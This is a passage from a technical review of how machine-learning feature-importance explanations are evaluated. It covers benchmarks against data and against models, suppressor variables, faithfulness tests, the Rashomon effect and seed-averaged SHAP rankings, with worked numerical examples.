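| Pol | AUROC | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| House 16H | AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Miami Housing | *R*² | 0.65 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
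| Super Conductivity | *R*² | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| SARCOS | *R*² | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Wave Energy | *R*² | 0.72 | −0.19 | −0.96 |

The AUROC in this table measures how well the forest separates yes cases from no cases, not how well a method ranks features. LMDI+ leads on every dataset, sometimes by a wide margin.

Some of the numbers are strange, though. A negative *R*² means that the forest predicted worse than always guessing the average outcome would. Selecting only useless features should produce an *R*² near zero, so a value of −0.96 suggests that the altered data misled the forest. On the Super Conductivity data, the *R*² for LMDI+ fell from 0.83 to 0.76 when the share of features kept rose from 10% to 30%. If the test measured only how much information the selected features contain, keeping more of them should not have lowered *R*² so much.

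One possible cause is the masking itself. Each case keeps a different set of features, so the new forest can learn from which features are missing as well as from the values that remain. If a method tends to keep income for rich applicants and drop it for average ones, a missing income value suggests that the applicant is average. A method could therefore score well because its choice of features encodes the prediction, even if it hasn't found the right features.

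Redundant features cause another problem. Suppose two signal features are nearly identical and a third, weaker one carries different information. If the forest is retrained on the top two features, a method that correctly ranks the two strong ones highest gives it nearly the same information twice. The forest may then do worse than if it had been given one strong feature and the weak one, even though the correct ranking would get full marks in a simulation. Retraining therefore measures whether a set of features is useful for prediction, which overlaps with the data target but isn't the same.

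Established scientific knowledge can provide a partial answer key for real data. Agarwal and colleagues ranked 5,000 genes as predictors of cancer-drug response in 472 cell lines, then compared the rankings with the gene-expression predictors identified by earlier work on the same cell lines. MDI+ placed all but one of these known predictors among the top five genes for their drugs. It ranked the exception, *MDM2*, 17th for the drug Nutlin-3, ahead of MDI-oob (22nd), TreeSHAP (30th), MDI (35th) and MDA (53rd). This comparison comes closer to the scientist's question than retraining does, although it concerns global rankings. Because the answer key is incomplete, a highly ranked gene that is missing from the literature may be a false lead or a discovery, and only a laboratory experiment can show which.

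## The view that explanations should be checked against the fitted model

In the United States, a lender that rejects a loan application must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the regulation and its purpose both require these reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. Suppose a bank's model rejected an applicant because of her postcode, which has no bearing on whether she would repay. The notice would be false if it instead named her income and debts because those features do predict default.

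Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Developers need faithful explanations too, since they can't correct the bank's model until they find out that it relies on the postcode. The data target can't be used to test faithfulness, because a method that ignored the model and always returned the signal features would have a perfect AUROC, even for a model that based every decision on noise.

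### Accurate models that don't use every signal feature

A model can predict well without using all the signal features, so it does not fully answer the objection for supporters of the data target to say that they only interpret models that predict well. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to tell two images apart. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The answer key counted both objects in each image as important. The trained network classified the two images with 100% accuracy.

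Zhang and colleagues then tested the two parts of each image separately. Accuracy was still 100% when only the edge objects were visible, but when only the central objects were visible it fell to 50%, no better than guessing. An explanation that gave the central objects no importance would therefore describe this network correctly but miss half of the answer key.

The network was trained on only two images, so it had little reason to use more than one object in each. The experiment therefore can't show how often networks trained on thousands of cases do the same, but it does prove that a network can reach perfect accuracy without using every informative object. Similarly, a model trained on a table with near-duplicate columns can ignore some of them and still predict accurately.

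When an explanation does badly in a test, the fault may lie with the explanation method or with the model. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) is named after this difficulty. In the earlier example with five features, the outcome was the sum of A and B. Suppose the forest relies on A, uses C, D and E slightly, and never splits on B. A perfectly faithful method then gives B a score of zero, below all three noise features. Only three of the six signal-noise pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as for a random ranking.

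Akhavan Rahnama also finds the blame problem in tests that retrain the model, because the new model may not represent the original one. The masking test in which LMDI+ did so well has this problem, since a retrained forest reveals little about how the original one made its predictions.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) accept part of this argument in *XAI-TRIS*, even though they judge explanations of image classifiers against the data, using the pixels that distinguish the classes. They concede that a model may use only some of these pixels, and that this must count as equally correct. Their metrics therefore penalise an omitted pixel less than a wrongly highlighted one, which AUROC does not do.

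### The objection to refitting

Because LMDI+ refits to the observed outcomes, its scores describe the refitted model and not the forest. In the earlier node with six cases, one split moves the prediction from 1 to 0 on the left and to 3 on the right. Suppose the split feature is noise and separated the outcomes by chance. LMDI+ may then give the feature a score of zero, but the forest's prediction for a case on the right is still 2 higher because of it. TreeSHAP reports the 2, which is correct for the forest, but this lowers its AUROC.

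LMDI+ can therefore beat a method that describes the forest accurately, so its lead in the simulations doesn't show that it explains forests better. Some of Liang and colleagues' wording could suggest otherwise. They introduce local importance methods as a way to find the features that "drive each observation's prediction", and suggest that using a model's internal structure can make explanations more faithful. But their experiments on signal recovery and masking don't test how faithfully an explanation describes the forest.

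The reply is that scientists want to recover these signal features. This is convincing for a biologist, but it doesn't help the loan applicant, because the forest that processed the application included splits that arose by chance.

One solution is to use the refitted model for the predictions as well. The LMDI+ scores and the intercept add up to the refitted model's prediction (or its log-odds, for a yes-or-no outcome), so they break down that model's predictions exactly. The comparison with TreeSHAP would still be uneven, because TreeSHAP was applied to the original forest. Running LIME on the refitted model would help show how much of LMDI+'s advantage comes from a better model and how much from a better way of scoring features.

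### A feature that helps by cancelling a disturbance

The two targets come apart most clearly over suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the outcome but improve its prediction. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simple example with two features:

$$x_1=y+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta$$

The outcome *y* is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and *η* is a random disturbance independent of *y*. The first feature, *x*<sub>1</sub> = *y* + *η*, is a noisy measurement of the outcome. The second, *x*<sub>2</sub> = *η*, is the disturbance alone, so a model using only this feature could do no better than chance. A model using both features can predict the outcome perfectly, because *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> = *y*.

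*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical case in which a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A reading that is normal at 80 may be alarming at 25, so a good model uses age to adjust the reading.

The table below gives the Shapley values for two cases, assuming a normally distributed disturbance with variance 1. The interventional version replaces an unknown feature with values from the whole population, while the observational version uses only values that occur together with the known features. Chen and colleagues link the choice between these versions to whether an explanation should be true to the model or true to the data.

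| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome *y* | 1 | −1 |
| Disturbance *η* | 2 | 2 |
| Features *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> | 3 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Prediction *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> | 1 | −1 |
| Interventional Shapley values | 3 and −2 | 1 and −2 |
| Observational Shapley values | 1.00 and 0.00 | −0.12 and −0.88 |

In the second case, both versions rank the suppressor first. Given only *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1, the outcome has an 88% probability of being 1, but with *x*<sub>2</sub> also known, it is certain to be −1. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a more general example, in which the disturbances in the two features have correlation *c* and standard deviations *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>. The best linear classifier gives the suppressor −*c s*<sub>1</sub>/*s*<sub>2</sub> times the weight of the informative feature, so the suppressor's weight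 can be more than twice as large in absolute value. LIME and both versions of SHAP give the suppressor a nonzero score whenever *c* isn't zero.

*ExplainerPFN* (2026) also summarises a practical drawback of each version. The interventional version queries the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. In the example, it would pair *x*<sub>1</sub> = 3 with *x*<sub>2</sub> = −2, which implies an impossible outcome of 5. The observational version avoids such inputs but has to estimate how the features depend on one another, and errors in that estimate carry over to the scores.

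By the model target, both features are important, because the prediction changes if either changes while the other stays fixed. Wilming, Haufe and their colleagues disagree, and propose a criterion based on the data:

$$X_j\ \text{is important}\;\Rightarrow\; X_j\not\perp Y$$

The symbol ⊥̸ means "is not statistically independent of". A method may count a feature as important only if the feature on its own is associated with the outcome, so only *x*<sub>1</sub> qualifies. A doctor who sees that age has a high score may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common among old people. Haufe and colleagues argue that auditors can be misled in the same way. A hiring model with a weight on sex may be exploiting a difference between men and women or removing an irrelevant difference from another feature, and an auditor can't tell which from the importance score.

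But the suppressor does matter for some questions. When a patient grows older, her blood pressure tends to rise too, and the prediction can stay the same. If a receptionist mistypes her age, however, the prediction changes because the recorded blood pressure stays the same. A hospital that wants to know how much harm a typing error could do needs the model target.

The data target is also ambiguous. In this example, the optimal predictor *m*, which Freiesleben and colleagues use to connect models to the world, is *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, so it uses both features. A scientist who wants to know which features a perfect model would use therefore gets a different answer from one who wants to know which features are associated with the disease. The usual definition of a signal feature doesn't settle which answer is right, because here the features are computed from the outcome.

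The criterion is only a necessary condition. It doesn't rule out noise features that are correlated with a signal feature, since these are usually associated with the outcome too. Read literally, it also excludes some features that determine the outcome. If the outcome is 1 exactly when two coin flips differ, each flip alone is independent of the outcome, although together they determine it. Clark and colleagues, whose benchmark includes a problem of this type, use a broader wording that also admits features associated with the outcome "by construction". Wilming and colleagues add that real suppressors will seldom be perfectly unrelated to the outcome, and that the correct score is then unclear.

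Methods that highlight suppressors tend to score well on tests that remove features. Removing *x*<sub>2</sub> in the example raises the model's mean squared error from 0 to 1, so a method that ranked *x*<sub>2</sub> highly looks faithful. Haufe and colleagues extend this criticism to tests that retrain the model after removing features, because a retrained model also predicts better with the suppressor than without it.

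The Pattern method passes the criterion in this example because it scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is 1 for *x*<sub>1</sub> and 0 for *x*<sub>2</sub>. LMDI+ would probably fail, because once a tree has split on *x*<sub>1</sub>, a split on *x*<sub>2</sub> becomes useful. The refit then has both raw features, and their difference is the best predictor. The simulations by Liang and colleagues contain no features like *x*<sub>2</sub>, so they couldn't reveal such a failure.

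### Models with a known answer

Akhavan Rahnama notes that asking for the true importance scores of a complicated model is contradictory, because anyone who could extract them would not need an explanation method. Many benchmarks that check explanations against the model therefore use a model whose workings the experimenter already knows.

In 2021 Riccardo Guidotti published a way to generate such models from rules or a formula instead of training them, so the decision process is known. One of the generators, Seneca-RC, starts from a formula that can include terms such as sines and cosines. For each case, it finds the nearest point on the boundary between the two classes and uses the formula's slope with respect to each feature at that point as the correct explanation. The generated classifiers lack the internal structure of a trained model, so they can only test methods that work from inputs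 and outputs, such as LIME and Kernel SHAP. They can't test TreeSHAP or LMDI+, which need trees.

The answer key is also no longer guaranteed to describe the model being explained if someone trains a new model on data from the generator. Akhavan Rahnama trains a logistic regression this way and finds that the key can disagree with the trained model. If an explanation then differs from the key, the fault could lie with either the explanation or the model.

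Later benchmarks use neural networks with weights set by hand. Zhang and colleagues built one that finds the most common colour in an image by counting pixels, so every pixel in the coloured patches is equally relevant. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks for tabular data, each designed to isolate one type of behaviour. They obtain the key by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, and recording how the output changes. For a network that computes 2*a* + 3*b*, the key for a case with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 is 2 for *a* and 6 for *b*.

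These networks are good at exposing faults. DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences from a reference input back through a network, had an average error of 62.9 on one of them, where the correct result was zero. Lee and colleagues found that a popular software library applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, and the error vanished when they corrected this. On an ordinary trained network the error had been only 0.002, too small for anyone to notice the fault.

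The same contrast is a reason for caution, because a method's performance on handcrafted networks may not carry over to trained ones. Lee and colleagues compared the two in a task with conflicting features, where one feature can cancel the effect of another. (A normal temperature, for example, is less reassuring if the patient has just taken medicine against fever.) The table gives the mean squared error of the importance scores, averaged over five trials:

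| Method | Handcrafted network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| LIME with a lasso penalty | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

LIME does better than DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on the handcrafted network but worse than both on the trained one. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes of the output along a path from a reference input to the case. In the handcrafted network, the conflict switches off a hidden unit, so the slope is zero and neither feature gets credit. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the conflict over many units, which would weaken the effect. The trained network's results are harder to interpret because it had learned the task imperfectly, yet the explanations were still scored against the designed function.

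Akhavan Rahnama prefers trained models that are simple enough to read. In a logistic regression, the log-odds of the prediction are a sum of terms, one for each feature:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)}=w_0+\sum_j w_jx_j$$

The term *w<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>* can serve as the true importance of feature *j* for this case. This avoids the blame problem, but Akhavan Rahnama admits that a method may explain a logistic regression well and still fail on the complicated models that people need it for.

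None of these keys comes from a random forest or gradient boosting. Tree ensembles do offer part of a key without special construction, because a feature that no tree splits on cannot affect the prediction. A method that gives such a feature a high score is wrong about the model. For features that appear in splits, the experimenter still has to decide what counts as the right score.

### Interventions on a trained model

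An experimenter can get the answers for checking an explanation from the trained model itself, by changing part of the input and recording how the prediction responds. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) builds on a benchmark of artificial bird pictures in which a part such as the wings can be removed to show the background behind it. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures are familiar to the model. The model doesn't have to be accurate, because a poor model's response to a missing part is as well defined as a better model's. One of the paper's classifiers, for time series, had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 0.63.

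For tabular data, they put three features on a grid from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A case belongs to the positive class if

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right)+0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right)+0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)>0.6$$

They trained a neural network on about four million samples, and it reached an F1 score of 0.98. The true importance of feature *j* is

$$g_j=f(x)-f(x^{(j)})$$

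where *f* is the trained network and *x*<sup>(*j*)</sup> is the same case with feature *j* lowered by one step. The altered case is still on the grid, so the network never has to deal with an unfamiliar kind of input.

They compared the key with the scores from six methods, using a similarity measure with a maximum of 1 and a divergence for which lower is better:

| Method | Similarity | Divergence |
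|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 | 0.092 |
| LORE | 0.784 | 1.204 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 | 1.983 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 | 2.011 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.601 | 2.315 |
| LIME | 0.560 | 3.806 |

The Gradient method, which rates a feature by the slope of the network's output, gets by far the best result, with a near-perfect score. But the answer key is based on lowering a feature by 0.01, which changes the output by about 0.01 times that slope. The method and the key are therefore almost the same calculation, and their agreement mainly confirms that the effect of a small change in a feature reflects the slope.

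Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP compared each case with an input of zeros, which is different from measuring the effect of lowering each feature by one step. For the function 0.5*x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.25*x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.125*x*<sub>3</sub> and a case with the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, lowering each feature by one step gives the three features 57%, 29% and 14% of the total importance. Setting each to zero gives them 23%, 51% and 26%. Both calculations are exact, but the first ranks *x*<sub>1</sub> highest and the second ranks *x*<sub>2</sub> highest. The similarity measure adds up the smaller of the two shares for each feature, which gives only 0.66 here. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measured between 0.60 and 0.64 for these three methods, so the low scores may come more from the choice of comparison than from any inaccuracy.

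The construction would need changes before it could test explanations of tree ensembles. A forest's output changes only where a feature crosses a threshold, so lowering a feature by 0.01 will often have no effect. With a larger step, the answer key would no longer be a slope, and a different explanation method might score best.

### Conflicting tests of faithfulness

Even with the model fixed, tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results. Shanklin and colleagues prove that for any two of three existing tests, there are cases in which they rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Infidelity checks whether the importance scores correctly predict how the output changes when the input changes. The other two tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, apply to explanations that select a few features. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when only the selected features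 remain, and a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those features are removed, and a large fall is good.

Duplicated features alone can make sufficiency and comprehensiveness favour different explanations. Suppose a loan model adds 0.6 to an applicant's score if either her declared income or the bank's own record of it is high, and 0.4 if her savings are high. All three are high, so her score is 1. One explanation names her declared income and another names her savings. Sufficiency favours declared income, because keeping only the named feature gives a score of 0.6 for declared income and 0.4 for savings. Comprehensiveness favours savings, because removing savings lowers the score to 0.6, while removing declared income leaves it at 1 since the bank's record is still high.

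Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement, and that anyone choosing a test must justify it based on the setting where people will use the explanation. When a table contains duplicated columns, the choice of test alone can determine which explanation method scores best.

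## The view that one fitted model cannot give a reliable ranking

When a bank retrains its credit model with a different random seed, the new model may predict as well as the old one but rely on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. If the effect is common, an explanation that passes a check against one fitted model may fail the same check after the next training run.

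Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, define the Rashomon set as all the models of one type whose error is within a margin ε of the lowest error that type can reach:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon=\Bigl\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \ell(f)\le\min_{f'\in\mathcal{F}}\ell(f')+\varepsilon\Bigr\}$$

If the best decision tree misclassifies 10% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every tree with an error of at most 11%. Donnelly and colleagues drew 124 cases from a known simulation, resampled them 500 times and computed the set each time. Its size varied from ten trees to more than ten thousand. In one resample, the importance of the feature *X*<sub>2</sub> ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the set, so some good models did not rely on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model relied on it.

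*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes how scientists who each explain a single model can draw different conclusions from identical data. Caraker and colleagues found an example in a widely used dataset with 30 measurements of 569 breast tumours. They trained 50 models with XGBoost, a gradient boosting library, and looked at "worst perimeter" and "worst area", two measurements with a correlation of 0.98. The flip rate, or how often retraining reverses the order of two features, was 48%, although each seed also changed the test set, which adds to the instability. A study that concluded from one model that perimeter matters more than area could almost as easily have concluded the opposite.

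The best argument for testing a set of models is that a ranking can't help a biologist learn about tumours if its order depends on the model seed, even if it accurately describes one model.

### Faithful, stable and complete

Let *φ<sub>j</sub>*(*f*) be the global importance of feature *j* in model *f*, for example its average absolute SHAP value. Caraker and colleagues consider three properties of a ranking:

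- It is faithful to a model *f* if it places *j* above *k* whenever *φ<sub>j</sub>*(*f*) > *φ<sub>k</sub>*(*f*).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, without ties.

They prove that no ranking has all three properties if the models have the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in the same correlated group, one model scores the first higher and another model scores the second higher.

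Two equally good credit models can illustrate the proof. Suppose the first gives income an importance of 0.40 and the applicant's debt ratio 0.35, while the second gives income 0.35 and the debt ratio 0.40. A complete ranking has to put one of these features first. If it puts income first for the first model, a stable ranking must do the same for the second, but a ranking faithful to the second model must put the debt ratio first. Starting with the debt ratio leads to the same contradiction with the first model.

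Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. Their definition of faithfulness is stricter than the argument requires. Read literally, it makes a tie unfaithful whenever the two features' scores differ, so faithfulness and stability would conflict even without completeness. Ties avoid the conflict only if a ranking counts as faithful whenever it doesn't contradict the model, which is how they treat ties in the rest of the paper.

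They acknowledge that requiring the same ranking for every model leads almost immediately to a contradiction. It is harder to determine when real models have the Rashomon property. Suppose two features play interchangeable roles in the data-generating process. Exchanging them inside any model gives another model with the same expected error but with their importance scores swapped. If the training algorithm is random and treats all columns alike, the two features are equally likely to be ranked in either order.

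Rankings differ between seeds only if the training involves some randomness. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and columns in XGBoost, all 50 seeds produced identical rankings, and only a change in the data could then change the order.

Two strongly correlated features can keep a stable order when one is much more important than the other. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and the length of the credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and the order never became unstable. In simulations with two correlated signal features, a difference of 0.2 between their coefficients (1.1 and 0.9, say) brought the flip rate to zero at correlations of 0.5 and 0.7. At a correlation of 0.99, the flip rate was still 48% with a difference of 1. The results conflict at a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, where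 one table gives a flip rate of 48% and a finer sweep gives zero, so it is unclear how different two strongly correlated features must be before their order becomes stable.

### Two versions of the flip rate

Caraker and colleagues use two versions of the flip rate. Suppose 14 of 20 models score feature A above feature B and the other six score B above A. One version is the share of models in the minority, here 6 of 20, or 30%. The other is the share of model pairs that disagree, here 84 of 190, or 44%. Flip rates from different experiments are therefore not always comparable.

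The first version has a simple approximation. Let Δ be the average gap between the two features' scores, and σ the standard deviation of that gap across models. If the gap is normally distributed, then

$$\text{flip rate}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A gap equal to its standard deviation gives a flip rate of 16%, and a gap twice as large gives about 2%. Caraker and colleagues compared the formula with 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. It was accurate when Δ/σ was at least 0.5. Below that it predicted an average flip rate of 40%, while the measured average was only 18%.

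Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values as MDA does, has the same problem as SHAP. On the breast tumour data, 91% of all feature pairs had a flip rate above 10% under permutation importance, compared with 41% under TreeSHAP.

### Why boosting favours one feature and forests share the credit

Suppose features A and B are strongly correlated and equally useful, and the first tree in a boosted model splits on A because of a tiny advantage in the sample. The errors left for later trees then contain much less of the signal that A and B share. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that this gives A a lasting advantage, so importance builds up on whichever feature was chosen first.

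To put a number on the advantage, Caraker and colleagues need axioms about tree growth that the impossibility theorem doesn't use. They assume that a feature's importance is proportional to its number of splits. They also assume that, in a model with *T* trees and a correlation of *r*, the first feature gets *T*/(2 − *r*²) splits and the other gets (1 − *r*²)*T*/(2 − *r*²). The idea is that once the model has used A, only the part of B that A doesn't predict is still useful, and that part has a variance of 1 − *r*². With 100 trees and a correlation of 0.9, the first feature gets 84 splits and the second gets 16. The ratio of their importance scores is

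$$\frac{\varphi_{\text{first}}}{\varphi_{\text{other}}}=\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

This assumes that the model captures everything the first feature has to offer, which a single split can't do. Splitting a normally distributed feature in the middle captures a share of 2/π, or about 64%, of its variance. The corrected formula replaces *r*² with (2/π)*r*². The table compares both formulas with ratios measured in XGBoost models of 100 trees:

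| | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 1.33 | 5.26 |
| Corrected formula | 1.19 | 2.06 |
| Measured, one split per tree | 1.32 | 1.99 |
| Measured, depth 3 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| Measured, depth 6 | 1.67 | 1.90 |
| Measured, depth 10 | 2.25 | 2.49 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the original formula is far too high for every depth. The correction works well at that correlation for trees with one split, but neither formula explains why trees of depth 3 split the credit so evenly, or why trees of depth 10 split it so unevenly at a correlation of only 0.5. Lean verifies that the original ratio follows from the axioms, but it can't verify that XGBoost obeys them. Caraker and colleagues describe their quantitative bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions.

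The explanation for the first feature's advantage is also incomplete. Suppose the outcome is the average of A and B, their correlation is 0.9, and each boosting step fits a straight line to one feature and adds a tenth of it to the model. At first, both features have a covariance of 0.95 with the outcome. After a step on A, the remaining error has a covariance of 0.855 with A and 0.8645 with B, so the next step uses B. The procedure keeps switching between the features, so neither gains a lasting advantage. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper on first-mover bias, and attribute the concentration in XGBoost to its threshold splits, deeper trees and random choice of columns.

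Their experiments do show concentration. In a group of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9, the top feature's share of the importance rose steadily as they added trees to one boosted model. When they divided the same number of trees among separately trained models and averaged the scores, the share stayed flat. They also trained a single model with about 15,000 trees. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.938 between runs, compared with 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model and 0.977 for averages over separate models. But the large model was also the least reproducible when the features were uncorrelated (0.955, against 0.972 for the tuned model), and it predicted worse at every level of feature correlation, so overfitting could explain part of its instability.

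If each of 100 trees in a random forest independently picks A or B for its first split, each feature gets 50 of these splits, give or take 5. With 10,000 trees, each gets 5,000, give or take 50, so the ratio of the two counts approaches 1.

Splitting the credit almost evenly between two features doesn't make their order stable, because a forest that uses A 52 times and B 48 times still ranks A first. But one of the two usually has a slight advantage in a given sample, and a large enough forest will detect it with almost any seed, which helps keep the order the same. On the breast tumour data, the average correlation between the rankings from different seeds was 0.922 for random forests and only 0.376 for a single tuned boosted model.

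### Averaging over 25 models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train *M* models with independent seeds and average each feature's SHAP importance over them. They call the method DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). Averaging divides the standard deviation of the gap by √*M*, so the flip rate of the averaged scores is about Φ(−Δ√*M*/σ). To keep it at or below 5%, the number of models must satisfy

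$$M\ \ge\ 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where 2.71 is the square of 1.645, the point that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. If the gap is a third of its standard deviation, the formula gives 2.71 × 9 = 24.4, so 25 models are enough. For worst perimeter and worst area the gap is only about 0.15 standard deviations, and the formula requires about 120 models.

In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. In another, it fell below 1%. For the features worst perimeter and worst area, the flip rate was still 29.8% with 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report that it reached zero with 50, but they had trained only 50 models in total. Unless they drew models with repetition, every average of 50 used the same models, so the ranking could not have flipped.

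If two features are interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough to rank them. Their average scores will still differ slightly in practice, so sorting by score gives an arbitrary order. Caraker and colleagues therefore report a tie unless the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

Averaged scores no longer describe the model that someone actually uses. Caraker and colleagues suggest telling a rejected loan applicant that income and debt ratio are "jointly the primary risk factors". That would be a false account of the decision if the bank's model relied on income and ignored the debt ratio. They recognise that debugging a deployed model is a different purpose, and advise people doing so to report that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

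A bank could avoid the conflict by averaging the 25 models' predictions to make its decisions. The Shapley values of an averaged prediction are the averages of the individual models' signed Shapley values, if they all use the same background cases. The averaged scores would then describe the deployed model exactly, but the bank would have to run 25 models for every application.

### How many datasets are affected

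Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each and counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. Of the 77 datasets, 71 had at least one pair correlated above 0.5, and 52 (68%) were unstable. The unstable share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

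The introduction to their paper gives the 68% as the share of datasets in which the "most important feature" changes, but the survey didn't measure that. A dataset counts as unstable even if the only two features that swap places are near the bottom of the ranking, where the order hardly matters.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models often fail to reveal a borderline pair. A pair with a true flip rate of 10% has only a 32% chance of exceeding the threshold, which requires at least three models to rank the pair in the opposite order from the rest. But a pair with a true flip rate of 5% also has a 7.5% chance of exceeding it, and such errors add up when a dataset has many pairs. Among 20 such pairs, if they were independent, the chance that at least one exceeded the threshold would be 79%. This may partly explain why datasets with many features look so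 much worse, and it means the true share could be lower or higher than 68%.

### From global rankings to single cases

The theorem is about global scores. Caraker and colleagues argue that local rankings should on average be at least as unstable as the global ranking, because averaging over cases removes some of the variation between models. This argument assumes that averaging leaves the gap between two features unchanged, but the gap can be much larger for an individual case than for the whole dataset.

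A global flip rate is a poor substitute for checking local rankings directly. Suppose half of all models compute 1.1*A* + 0.9*B* and the other half compute 0.9*A* + 1.1*B*, where both features have a mean of zero and the same variance. Each feature then ranks first globally in half of the models. For a case with *A* = 2 and *B* = 0.5, however, the interventional Shapley values are 2.2 and 0.45 in the first kind of model and 1.8 and 0.55 in the second, so every model ranks *A* first. The two kinds of model disagree only about cases in which *A* and *B* are similar in magnitude, which make up about 28% of cases if the features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. The average local flip rate is then 14%, compared with a global flip rate of 50%.

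Caraker and colleagues report one direct result for local scores. They simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 XGBoost models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 denied applicants, the main reason for denial depended on the model. This figure may include applicants for whom only one of the 25 models disagreed, so it isn't comparable with a flip rate of 43%. The result still suggests that unstable explanations can affect many people at a correlation of only 0.7.

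### When a flip changes the AUROC

A flip lowers the AUROC only if it moves a noise feature above a signal feature. In the earlier example with five features, the AUROC would stay at 5/6 if the signal features A and B exchanged their scores. If A exchanged scores with the noise feature C, only four of the six pairs would be in the right order, and the AUROC would fall to 0.67.

Most of the simulations by Caraker and colleagues can't show such a drop. In the main simulation of their first-mover paper, the outcome depends on the averages of ten groups of five correlated features, and one group's coefficient is zero. The features in each group are therefore either all signal or all noise. The answer key also gives all five equal importance, which favours any method that spreads credit evenly, as Caraker and colleagues point out.

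One test used a signal feature and a correlated noise feature. The outcome was twice the signal feature plus random noise, and each of the 50 runs had 5,000 cases. At a correlation of 0.9, no method ranked the noise feature first in any run. A single tuned model gave it 6.8% of the total importance. Averaging over seeds raised this to 7.4%, and the full DASH pipeline raised it to 8.9%. At a correlation of 0.95, the pipeline gave it 17.3%. The pipeline hides at least half of the columns from each tree so that different models will use different features, which probably forces some trees to use the noise feature. Hiding columns makes sense if the correlated features are equally important, but not if one of them is noise.

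With a few hundred cases and a low PVE, a noise feature nearly identical to a signal feature can by chance predict the outcome slightly better in the sample. Averaging over model seeds would then rank the noise feature first more consistently. If the models instead choose between the two at random, reporting a tie makes the AUROC vary less from run to run but doesn't raise its average, because a tie scores half a point and a random choice also averages half a point.

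### Resampling the data as well

Averaging over model seeds does not remove the variation that comes from the data. Caraker and colleagues measured both sources of variation by combining seven simulated datasets with seven model seeds. For a single tuned model, the seed accounted for 41% of the variance in importance and the data for 38%. For DASH, the seed accounted for 16% and the data for 74%.

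The Rashomon Importance Distribution (RID) of Donnelly and colleagues deals with both. It draws *B* bootstrap samples of the data, finds the Rashomon set *R<sub>b</sub>* of each sample, and records the importance of feature *j* in every model. The estimated probability that the importance is at most *k* is

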